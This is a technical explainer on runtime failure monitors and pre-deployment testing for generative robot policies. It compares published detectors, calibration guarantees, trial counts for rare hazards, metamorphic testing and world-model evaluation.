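There is little public evidence of such indecision outside the laboratory. Video from Austin in June 2025 shows a robotaxi wavering at a junction, but the car's movements can't show whether its software switched between two valid routes, received a new destination or changed its estimate of the surroundings.

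## Runtime monitors: which failures give a warning

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm when the robot seems likely to fail. The robot can then stop, back away or hand over to an operator. The rule that reopened the gripper after a failed grasp was a monitor for one known fault. A general monitor has no list of faults, so it relies on indirect signals: the spread of the policy's sampled actions, changes of plan between chunks, unfamiliar camera images, or the network's activations.

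### Variance and entropy

At a fork, the variance of several chunks sampled for the same observation is a poor measure of a generative policy's uncertainty, because it can be the same whether or not some of the plans would fail. If half the samples are at −1 and half at +1, the policy has two precise, valid plans and the variance is 1. The variance is also 1 if the samples spread evenly from −1.73 to +1.73, but then a quarter of them lead into the crate.

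Entropy separates the two cases. Divide the range into eight equal bins, and let $p_i$ be the share of samples in bin $i$. The entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i .$$

The two sharp modes fill two bins equally, which gives 1 bit. The even spread fills all eight, which gives 3 bits.

Entropy can also be misleading because it rises with the number of valid routes. Sixteen equally likely routes, each in its own bin, have an entropy of 4 bits, which is higher than that of the aimless spread. Entropy also depends on bin width, and would be zero if one bin were wide enough to hold both routes.

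### FIPER and STAC

FIPER, the monitor that Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, propose, combines entropy with a measure of novelty. It needs successful runs of the policy but no failed ones, and it works in four steps:

1. A network with fixed random weights converts the policy's internal summary of the observation into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce that list, using successful runs only. It does this badly for unfamiliar observations, so the distance between the two lists measures novelty.
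2. The policy samples between 30 and 256 chunks, depending on the task. For each future time step, the program sorts the sampled positions of the robot's hand into bins and calculates their entropy. It then adds up the entropies over the chunk.
3. The program sums each score over a window of recent predictions, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.
4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds, which it calculates from 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot.

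The last step is there because a policy can cope with some unfamiliar scenes. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested three novelty scores on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When the box had unfamiliar dimensions, the policy still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs, but all three scores raised an alarm in every successful run.

Adding up the entropies of the time steps loses information about how the steps depend on each other. Suppose half the sampled paths stay to the left of the crate and half stay to the right. Each time step then contributes 1 bit. The total would be the same if the side were chosen independently for the first and second halves of each path, even though half of the paths would then cut through the crate.

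STAC, from Agia and colleagues, detects changes of plan instead. At each prediction it samples a batch of chunks and compares it with the previous batch over the time steps that both cover. It measures the statistical distance between the two distributions, so differences between random draws from an unchanged distribution don't count as a change. The distance should be large when the policy's plan keeps changing.

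Römer and colleagues compared the two monitors on five tasks. The table shows the percentage of failed runs in which each monitor raised an alarm and the percentage of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm.

| Task | FIPER, failures caught | FIPER, false alarms | STAC, failures caught | STAC, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks, simulated | 75 | 43 | 9 | 14 |
| Stacking blocks, simulated | 84 | 38 | 35 | 4 |
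| Push-T, simulated | 98 | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| Folding a rope, real | 100 | 30 | 69 | 36 |
| Pushing a chair, real | 100 | 7 | 100 | 25 |
| Average | 91 | 35 | 52 | 17 |

FIPER caught far more failures but raised twice as many false alarms. At its average rates, if 20 of 100 runs failed, it would catch 18 of the failures and raise 28 false alarms. The researchers chose each monitor's window and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so the monitors would probably do worse on a new task. The two real tasks had only 20 test runs each.

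Römer and colleagues argue that STAC treats an ordinary choice between modes as uncertainty. At the start of the corridor, 60 per cent of the samples go left. Once the robot has moved 20 centimetres to the left, almost all do. The share going left has risen by about 40 percentage points between two predictions, although the robot has only carried out one of its plans.

In the table, this problem appears as missed failures. On the three simulated tasks, which all offer several ways to proceed, STAC caught less than half of the failures but rarely raised a false alarm. The successful runs used for calibration probably contain the same harmless jumps, which raise the threshold above the level that real indecision reaches. FIPER has a milder version of this weakness. If the demonstrators' actions varied widely, entropy is high even in successful runs, which raises the threshold and can make FIPER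 miss failures.

STAC did better in its original form. Agia and colleagues added up the distances over the whole run and reported a balanced accuracy above 90 per cent on Push-T. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. On runs from the same published data, Römer and colleagues measured 71 per cent for STAC with a window of 15 predictions, and 71 per cent for FIPER. They object to running totals because a failed run usually lasts longer than a successful one, so its total grows larger whatever the policy does, and an alarm based on length comes late.

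### What calibration guarantees

To set a threshold, the designer can record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and take the 46th smallest of these values. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any of the 51 possible ranks. It therefore exceeds the threshold with a probability of 5/51, or just under 10 per cent. This method, *conformal prediction*, works whatever the distribution of the scores. For $M$ runs and a permitted false-alarm rate $\delta$, the threshold is the value with rank

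$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta)\rceil .$$

To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the method needs at least 19 successful runs, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of runs. With the 10 runs available for the real tasks, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it while catching no failures. Requiring two signals at once before raising an alarm preserves the guarantee because it can't add alarms, but the monitor may then catch fewer failures. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee about failures would require failed runs for calibration.

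FIPER's average of 91 per cent comes from a threshold without such a guarantee. That threshold is calculated separately for each moment of the run, so a successful run has many chances to exceed it. If a run had 20 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 64 per cent of successful runs would set off at least one. The real rate is lower because successive scores resemble each other.

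With the two kinds of threshold that the proof covers, FIPER caught 72 and 59 per cent of failures, and its alarms came later. The false-alarm rates were 16 and 13 per cent, still above the permitted 1 to 10 per cent. One reason is that the tests included changed scenes, while the proof holds only if conditions stay the same. The researchers also used the same runs to train the novelty network and set the thresholds, which violates another condition of the proof.

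### Detectors trained on failed runs

If failed runs are available, a detector can learn to recognize failure from them. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network that reads the last-layer activations of a vision-language-action model and outputs a failure score. The training runs are labeled as successes or failures, but the labels don't include when things went wrong.

A common measure of such detectors is the ROC-AUC. It is the percentage of randomly chosen pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher score, so 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On tasks that the detector had not seen in training, *SAFE* reports an average of 78.0 when the score covers the whole run.

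Autoregressive policies provide a probability for every token, which a monitor can use for warnings. Four measures of token uncertainty scored only between 50 and 69 on unseen tasks. Low probabilities can simply mean that several actions are good, as at a fork. STAC scored 85 for π0-FAST but only 48 for π0 on the same benchmark. These tests used 10 sampled chunks instead of the original 256. Sampling 10 chunks instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while reading the activations took less than a millisecond.

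*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the commands that the policy already produces. For each new chunk, the detector calculates the mean squared difference from the previous chunk over the steps they share, and the overall size of the commands in the new chunk. The researchers expect oversized corrections to precede many failures. A network with about 24,000 parameters combines these two numbers with the elapsed time and the task instruction, and outputs a probability of failure.

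They compared this detector with the one from *SAFE* after training both on the same runs, 50 per task. The scores below use only the first quarter of each run. "Unseen" means tasks absent from the detector's training data.

| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe, seen | SAFE, seen | ActProbe, unseen | SAFE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 80.1 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 76.3 | 80.9 | 73.8 | 67.9 |
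| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | 70.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 71.0 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | 82.7 | 74.7 | – | – |
| Average | 77.3 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 64.8 |

The two perform about equally on familiar tasks, but ActProbe is clearly better on new ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the activations mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, so a detector that reads them learns too much about the training scenes. Their own detector also depends on the task. Its score on coffee-making tasks fell from 82.3 to 40.0 when they gave it the instruction for an unrelated kind of task.

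ActProbe's advantage over FIPER was small. In one setting with π0.5, ActProbe scored 72.1 on unseen tasks and the researchers' reproduction of FIPER scored 71.0. FIPER, however, doesn't need any failed runs.

These scores may partly reflect run length. Suppose a successful run ends after 20 chunks and a failed one continues to the time limit of 40. If the first quarter is measured by each run's own length, as the paper's definition suggests, it contains 5 chunks of the successful run and 10 of the failed one. A detector that used only elapsed time could then tell the two apart, and ActProbe receives elapsed time as an input. If it learned that long runs usually fail, that could explain why its scores for whole runs reach 99 on unseen tasks.

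Chunk disagreement also depends on how the robot executes its plans. If it completes every chunk before predicting again, successive chunks share no steps. Real-time chunking removes much of the disagreement by design. A method that suppresses switching may therefore also remove the warning signs of other failures.

### What a score of 74 means for an operator

An operator has to choose an alarm threshold, and with a score of 74, any choice misses many failures or raises many false alarms. If the scores of failed and successful runs followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs would catch about 35 per cent of failures. In 100 runs with 20 failures, it would give seven correct alarms and eight false ones, and miss 13 failures. Catching 90 per cent of failures would mean false alarms in about 65 per cent of successful runs.

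On a real humanoid robot, ActProbe classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, compared with five for the SAFE detector and one for a single-sample version of STAC. The better of always raising an alarm and never raising one would have been right at least 12 times. The threshold came entirely from simulation, so the guarantee about false alarms didn't apply to the real robot.

A correct alarm must also come early enough. *LM-X* (2026) reports that, in seven real tasks, its alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure, with false alarms in 10 per cent of successful runs. A second and a half is plenty for an automatic stop, but not for a person who first has to look at the robot. The model predicts the uncertainty of its own actions, and the alarm responds to a sudden rise in uncertainty rather than a steady high level, which may only mean that the current step is delicate.

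Developers can also train the policy's own confidence to match the outcome of its runs. *CalVLA* (2026) reports that the trained confidence separated failures from successes better than several measures taken from an unchanged policy. But the robot's average success rate fell, and it was unclear whether the method beat a simple linear detector.

### Failures that trigger no alarm

The following table shows how the three signals should respond to different failures, based on how the signals work rather than on measured rates.

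| Failure | Entropy of samples | Disagreement between chunks | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression policy averages two routes | Always zero | Small | Small |
| Generator produces a chunk between two routes | Barely higher than at any fork | Possibly large at the next prediction | Small at first |
| Robot switches routes between chunks | Same as at any fork | Large | Small |
| Policy replays an old action in a changed scene | Low | Small | Large if the change is visible |
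| Harmful action within a familiar mode | Low | Small | Large only if the hazard changes the image |

A regression policy has no spread to measure, because all 256 samples from it are the same action chunk. Calibration can also be impossible, as in the tissue-grasping experiment, where the regression policy had no successful runs from which to calculate a threshold.

In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) compare the action chunks from the original network and four copies with small random changes to their weights. All five use the same starting noise if the policy needs any. The chunks should differ where the training data don't determine the action. This also works with the regression head of OpenVLA-OFT, but it would probably not reveal averaging. With a squared-error loss and conflicting recordings, the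 data determine the mean as firmly as they would determine a single route. All five networks should therefore predict the same path into the crate.

Sampling doesn't solve this for generative policies, because the entropy is computed from the whole batch of samples, not from the chunk that the robot executes. If 8 per cent of a flow policy's samples fall in one bin between two equally likely routes, the entropy rises only from 1 bit to 1.3, and it is the same whether the robot executes a good chunk or one from that bin.

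Replay is hard to detect for a different reason. A policy that repeats a memorised movement can produce nearly identical samples and keep to the same plan, so it appears confident. Lee and Har tested several signals with π0.5 after moving the objects in LIBERO scenes. In the Object group, where the policy succeeded in 21 per cent of runs, FIPER's entropy score had a ROC-AUC of 43. Failed runs tended to have lower entropy than successful ones, as expected if the robot was confidently reaching for the old position. The altered weights did better, but their score of 64 is still low.

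In the Goal group, the same entropy score reached 89, so its usefulness can vary greatly from one set of tasks to another. In the Spatial group, variance scored 94 and entropy 84. This fits the estimate by Datres and colleagues that LIBERO has only about one mode per state, because variance then doesn't rise just because several different actions would work.

STAC also has difficulty detecting confident errors. It caught 44 per cent of failures in which the policy stuck to a consistent plan. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two caught 93 per cent, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o, one of the models they used in 2024, took an average of 14 seconds to answer. That may be fast enough when a robot is stuck, but not when it is about to hit something.

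Novelty is the most direct warning of replay, but its threshold is hard to set. The lookup-table policy of He and colleagues switches to a safe fallback if no stored observation is similar enough to the current one. In one version, a threshold of 0.75 flagged two of seven altered scenes, and the table retrieved the right movement in the other five. A threshold of 0.9 flagged all seven, so it would have stopped the robot five times when its action was correct. FIPER avoids many such stops by also requiring high entropy, but it then misses confident replays, even in obviously new scenes. A version that raises an alarm on either signal would catch more of these cases. With a constant threshold, that version caught 93 per cent of failures in the five-task comparison, but it also raised an alarm in 57 per cent of successful runs.

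A harmful action within a familiar mode may trigger none of these signals. If a bystander's foot is next to the crate and only slightly changes the image, the robot can follow its usual route precisely and run over the foot. Training the detector on labelled runs doesn't solve this if the labels record only whether the robot arrived, because it then learns to give such runs a low failure score.

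## Testing before deployment: estimating rare dangerous actions

Monitors miss some dangerous actions, so testers have to find those before the robot starts work. The test that can reveal a dangerous action depends on what causes the action.

### Three sources of danger

Sometimes the demonstrations themselves include a dangerous action. Suppose in 1 of every 100 recordings, the operator drove the robot past the crate so fast and so close that the robot clipped a colleague's shoe. A generative policy that copies the demonstrators' distribution will do the same in about 1 per cent of its runs. People can find this harmful mode by watching the recordings if they look for harm as well as checking whether the robot arrived.

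If one of 100 recordings of the same situation shows a harmful action, a policy that outputs the median action or the most probable token would drop it. This depends on the action's share within each situation, not across the whole dataset. If only two recordings show somebody standing next to the crate, and the robot clipped that person in both, the harmful action is the majority there, and even a policy that outputs the most probable token can learn it.

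A dangerous action can also lie between two harmless modes. No recording contains it, so an audit of the data can at most show where the demonstrators' routes divide. Sampling the policy at that point can reveal the dangerous action. In the evenly split corridor, a generator with a Lipschitz constant of 10 sends at least 3.4 per cent of its samples into the crate, so a tester who draws 87 chunks there has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collision course. At a tenth of a second per chunk, this takes about nine seconds, and the robot doesn't have to move. A regression policy outputs its average action every time, so one sample is enough to reveal it.

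Replay is harder to find because the action is harmless in the scene where the operator recorded it. The recordings look fine, and so does every action sampled from the policy in a familiar scene. The danger appears only when the tester changes the scene, for example by moving the crate into the robot's usual path.

### How many trials are enough

If each run is dangerous with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one dangerous run in $n$ trials is

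$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 1 per cent hazard and 100 trials, this gives 63 per cent, so more than a third of such test series would find nothing. The number of trials rises quickly for rarer hazards:

| Rate of dangerous runs | Chance of seeing one in 100 trials | Trials for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 29,956 |

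With 95 per cent confidence, 299 trials without an incident only rule out incident rates above 1 per cent. A robot that passes the crate 500 times a day could still hit somebody up to five times a day. Similarly, a reviewer auditing a large dataset has to watch 299 randomly chosen recordings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful mode that makes up 1 per cent of the dataset.

The trials often aren't independent. Suppose a policy is safe in 99 per cent of room layouts and always dangerous in the rest. Testing ten layouts 30 times each has only a 10 per cent chance of including a dangerous one, whereas using the same 300 runs to test 300 layouts once each has a 95 per cent chance.

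With a deterministic policy, repeating an identical scene in a simulator adds no information, because the robot does the same thing every time. On a real robot, camera noise changes the images slightly, but the repeats cover only a tiny range of observations. The 299 trials therefore need 299 different scenes, drawn from the conditions in which the robot will work.

Testers can run fewer trials by starting them in situations where they expect failures. If one run in eight reaches a fork, and 8 per cent of those runs end in a collision, the overall rate is 1 per cent. Starting every trial at the fork reduces the number needed from 299 to 36. But the tester needs to know how often the robot will meet such forks to convert the result into an overall rate.

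### Choosing the mode through the starting noise

A flow policy's starting noise largely determines which mode it takes, so a tester who controlled the noise could trigger a rare mode instead of waiting for it. *MOSS* trains policies to allow this control. The designer labels each demonstration with its mode, and each mode gets its own bell curve of starting noise. During training, each demonstration is paired with noise drawn from its mode's curve, and the network never receives the label. On the robot, the user selects a mode by drawing noise from its curve.

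A small network estimates how strongly the modes diverge at the current moment by comparing the variation between modes with the variation within each mode. The curves move apart at a fork and almost merge where all the demonstrations look alike, which lets the modes share training data.

The paper measures the *guidance rate*, the share of runs that both succeed and use the requested mode. On four simulated tasks with two modes each, the rate was 86 to 100 per cent. On three real tasks, it averaged 84 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for a flow policy that received the mode label as an ordinary input. When asked to open the upper of two drawers, this flow policy opened a drawer in 17 of 20 runs, but always the lower one. A test that accepted either drawer would have reported 85 per cent success.

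*MOSS* also recovered rare modes. In three simulated tasks, 10 of the 100 demonstrations showed the rare mode and 90 showed the other. When asked for the rare mode, the robot carried it out in over 90 per cent of runs. Ten examples were enough because the shared network had learned from the other 90 the parts of the movement common to both modes.

Testers could use this to produce a suspicious mode on demand and examine it, and operators could avoid that mode afterwards. But the designer must fix the list of modes before training. If the robot clips somebody's shoe in 1 per cent of the recordings labelled "left", a request for "left" may still produce that action about 1 per cent of the time. The guidance rate also groups missed grasps and paths between two options together as failures, so it doesn't show whether separate curves reduce dangerous in-between actions.

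Ordinary training doesn't guarantee even this much control. *Not All Policies Are Equal*, a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Washington, found that flow policies with a low training loss can respond unreliably to their starting noise. Many noise values may produce nearly the same movement, so a tester could try hundreds and still see little of what the policy learned from other recordings.

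### Whether fixed noise removes a hazard

A simpler approach is to give the policy the same noise every time. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues searched for a single noise vector that improves a trained policy without changing its weights. They drew random vectors, ran the robot several times with each, and kept the best one, which they call a golden ticket.

The choice of noise vector strongly affected success. A real arm picked up a cube in 40 of 50 runs when it used fresh noise for each chunk of actions. The researchers also tried six fixed vectors, 25 times each, then tested the best and worst again. The best succeeded in 49 of 50 new runs and the worst in 2 of 48. Golden tickets, the fixed vectors chosen for their high success rates, did better than fresh noise in 38 of 43 simulated and real tasks.

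Fixed noise makes an ordinary flow policy deterministic, so in any one scene the robot either always does the dangerous thing or never does it. In the corridor, the noise value that separates left from right depends on how the operators split in that scene. Suppose the policy always uses a noise value of 1, and the bridge region, where noise values send the robot between the two routes, is 0.2 wide. If the operators split evenly, 1 is far from the bridge region and the robot always passes safely. If about 82 to 86 per cent of them went left, 1 falls inside the bridge region and every run ends up between the routes. If the policy drew fresh noise for each run, only about 5 per cent of runs in those same scenes would end up there.

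Fixed noise can therefore remove a hazard from a workplace where the scene hardly changes. If the scene varies, fixed noise may only move the hazard into particular scenes, and a test that repeats one safe scene 299 times will miss it. Apart from physical variation between runs, one run per scene is enough when the noise is fixed, so testing a broad set of scenes becomes more efficient.

A ticket's success can depend on the test used to choose it. Patil and colleagues tried ten noise vectors on a banana-picking policy, five times each at one location, and one succeeded all five times. At four other locations, that vector succeeded in 68 per cent of runs, compared with 50 per cent for fresh noise. Its perfect score may also have been partly luck. If all ten vectors had a true success rate of 70 per cent, the chance that at least one would succeed in all five runs would be 84 per cent.

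Differences between tasks were even larger. For SmolVLA on LIBERO-Goal, one vector scored 100 per cent on the first task and zero on several others. No single vector beat fresh noise on average across a whole group of ten tasks. The search also scores vectors only on task success, so a vector that makes the arm graze a person's hand and then pick up the cube would receive the full score.

### Comparing runs in related scenes

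Testing hundreds of scenes requires a way to judge each run. *Metamorphic testing* does this without specifying the correct movement for every scene. The tester changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect and compares the runs before and after the change.

Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, used five such changes. A synonym in the instruction, an irrelevant object away from the target, or slightly different lighting should leave the robot's path about the same. Negating the instruction or moving the target should change the path. They compared paths using the Fréchet distance. If one person walks along each path, free to change speed but not to turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect them the whole way.

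If the target moves by $\Delta p$, the distance $d$ between the paths should satisfy

$$\alpha\|\Delta p\|\le d\le \beta\|\Delta p\|,$$

where the tester chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A robot that replays its old movement has a distance near zero and breaks the lower limit. This makes the rule a direct test for the third source of danger.

The researchers started from 1,864 simulated runs in which one of five vision-language-action models had completed its task. They applied each of the five changes separately to every run, giving 9,320 new runs, and compared the results with the simulator's standard check of whether the task was complete. The method's limitation is its threshold for a meaningful difference between paths.

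| Limit | Flagged only by task check | Flagged only by path comparison | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

With the 10-centimetre limit, path comparison caught 85 per cent of the runs that failed the task check, but with the 30-centimetre limit only 33 per cent. At the loosest limit, the irrelevant object caused the most violations of any change in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

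Safe behaviour can also count as a violation. In the corridor, a policy that samples its route often takes different sides in two runs of the same scene, so the paths are more than a metre apart even though both are safe. Valle and colleagues fixed the random seed that sets up each scene, but that alone doesn't fix the policy's own noise. Using the same starting noise in both runs, or comparing batches of runs, would reduce these false alarms.

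### Predicting failures from edited images

*Red teaming* means looking for conditions in which a system fails. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to find such conditions without running the robot in them. Their program uses an image generator to edit camera images from the start of ordinary runs, for instance by adding a person near the table. It then measures how far the policy's internal summary of each edited image is from its summaries of the training images.

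The program sets its alarm threshold from the policy's ordinary success rate. If the robot normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the program chooses a threshold that flags 35 per cent of ordinary images. If that threshold then flags 90 per cent of the images with a certain edit, the program predicts a 10 per cent success rate under that edit.

The researchers checked the predictions for 12 changes and two diffusion policies in more than 500 real runs. Predicted and measured success differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 runs per condition, a measured success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 points, so part of the difference is measurement noise. The method also ranked the changes fairly well. It correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce success much more than a person nearby. Changing the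 height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65 to 10 per cent, while the person made little difference.

However, the method doesn't predict what the robot will do. It can't distinguish a robot that stops from one that hits the table, and an unchanged success rate near a person doesn't show that the arm kept its distance. It also can't detect changes that don't affect the image, such as a heavier object. Because it detects unfamiliar images, it isn't suited to finding a harmful mode or an in-between action in a familiar scene.

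### Testing a policy in generated video

A *world model* predicts future camera images from the current images and the robot's actions. If the policy receives these predictions as its next observations, it can complete a whole run without a robot or a hand-built simulator. Testers can also add hazards that would be too dangerous to set up in reality.

The predicted success rates often follow the real ones closely. The correlation was 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), 0.95 in *ProWorld* (2026) and 0.98 in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), where 1 means that predicted and real rates plotted against each other fall on a straight line. The last result covers six policies in 90 real sessions each. That test was easier because the world model received the actions the policies had taken in reality, so the policies didn't have to react to generated images. In the *ProWorld* comparison, two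 other world models reached only 0.33 and 0.67.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. In *ProWorld*, the best-fit line gives a predicted success rate of about 11 per cent for a policy that never succeeds in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a similar bias in its baseline model, which showed tasks being completed after failed grasps. Further training with altered actions reduced the average error in the model's success rates, measured against a simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Errors of that size are acceptable for ranking policies but far too large for measuring a 1 per cent hazard.

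World models also predict how a policy fails less reliably than how often it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator. On tasks for two-armed robots, the models' estimates of how often policies chose a wrong goal or carried out a right one badly were off by 16 to 33.5 percentage points on average. The researchers then looked for small scene changes, such as moving a basket, that sharply reduced a policy's success. The world models underestimated the drop in success in 95.2 per cent of these comparisons. A tester who relied on world models could easily miss a dangerous replayed action, because the danger depends on this kind of small scene change.

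One likely reason is that world models train mostly on successful runs. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered sequences in a simulator to confirm which ones failed. A world model fine-tuned on the standard data predicted success for 80 per cent of 484 failing sequences. Adding such failures to the training data reduced this to an average of 38 per cent over four training runs.

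Along with this improvement, the share of successful runs that the model labelled as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent in the training run reported in most detail. A low rate of false successes can also simply mean that the model labels almost every run a failure. On one group of long tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of the failures, but it also labelled 99 per cent of the successes as failures.

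These error rates change the number of trials a tester needs. If a world model fails to show the danger in a random 80 per cent of dangerous runs, a 1 per cent hazard appears in only 0.2 per cent of generated runs, and a tester needs 1,497 runs instead of 299 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the model misses 38 per cent, the tester needs 482. Runs are easy to generate, so the extra runs may be practical. But if the model never generates a certain kind of collision, the tester will not find it, however many runs they generate.

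Gao and colleagues add that the published agreement holds only for the policies and measures tested. It doesn't show that a world model can predict a single run or evaluate a new family of policies. Even an updated version of the same policy can reach states where nobody has checked the world model, so the comparison with real runs has to be repeated.

### From task failure to harm

Nearly all of these studies measure whether the robot completed its task, so even a success rate of 99 per cent puts no upper limit on the rate of harm.

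Collisions are the best-documented kind of harm, mostly in simulation. In *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching*, Clémente, Brunswic and colleagues (2026) trained a flow policy that picked up a cube and took it to a target in 99.8 per cent of runs. When they put an obstacle between the cube and the target, success fell to about 21 per cent, with frequent collisions. They then used the obstacle's known position to push each predicted movement away from it as the policy turned noise into actions. The standard version of this correction raised success to 36 per cent, and their own version raised it to 81 per cent. About one run in five still failed, but the success rate doesn't show how many of those runs were collisions.

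Ordinary task checks can miss unstable grasps and small collisions. In the study by Valle and colleagues, two experts reviewed a sample of 192 flagged runs. The task checks had often accepted runs with these problems, while the path comparison frequently flagged them.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) made the clearest search for danger to people in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They used Google's Veo 2 video model to test policies for a two-armed robot, and checked its success predictions against more than 1,600 real runs. The model ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. They then generated scenes with hazards and looked for unsafe behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand with its gripper when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it.

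When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This shows that a world model can find real dangers, including harmful actions in runs where the robot completes the task. But the paper gives only examples, without rates or a measure of how many dangerous actions the video model missed. The generated runs lasted only eight seconds, and contact with small objects was sometimes unrealistic, with new objects appearing spontaneously.

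So far, researchers have used injury data mainly in written and visual tests. Choromanski and colleagues describe the ASIMOV benchmark, which uses hospital injury reports to ask language models about dangerous situations. These questions test whether a model can identify a hazard, but not how a policy moves a robot near one. To estimate the risk to people, researchers would need to record every contact, its force and the robot's smallest distance from a person, in successful runs as well as failed ones.
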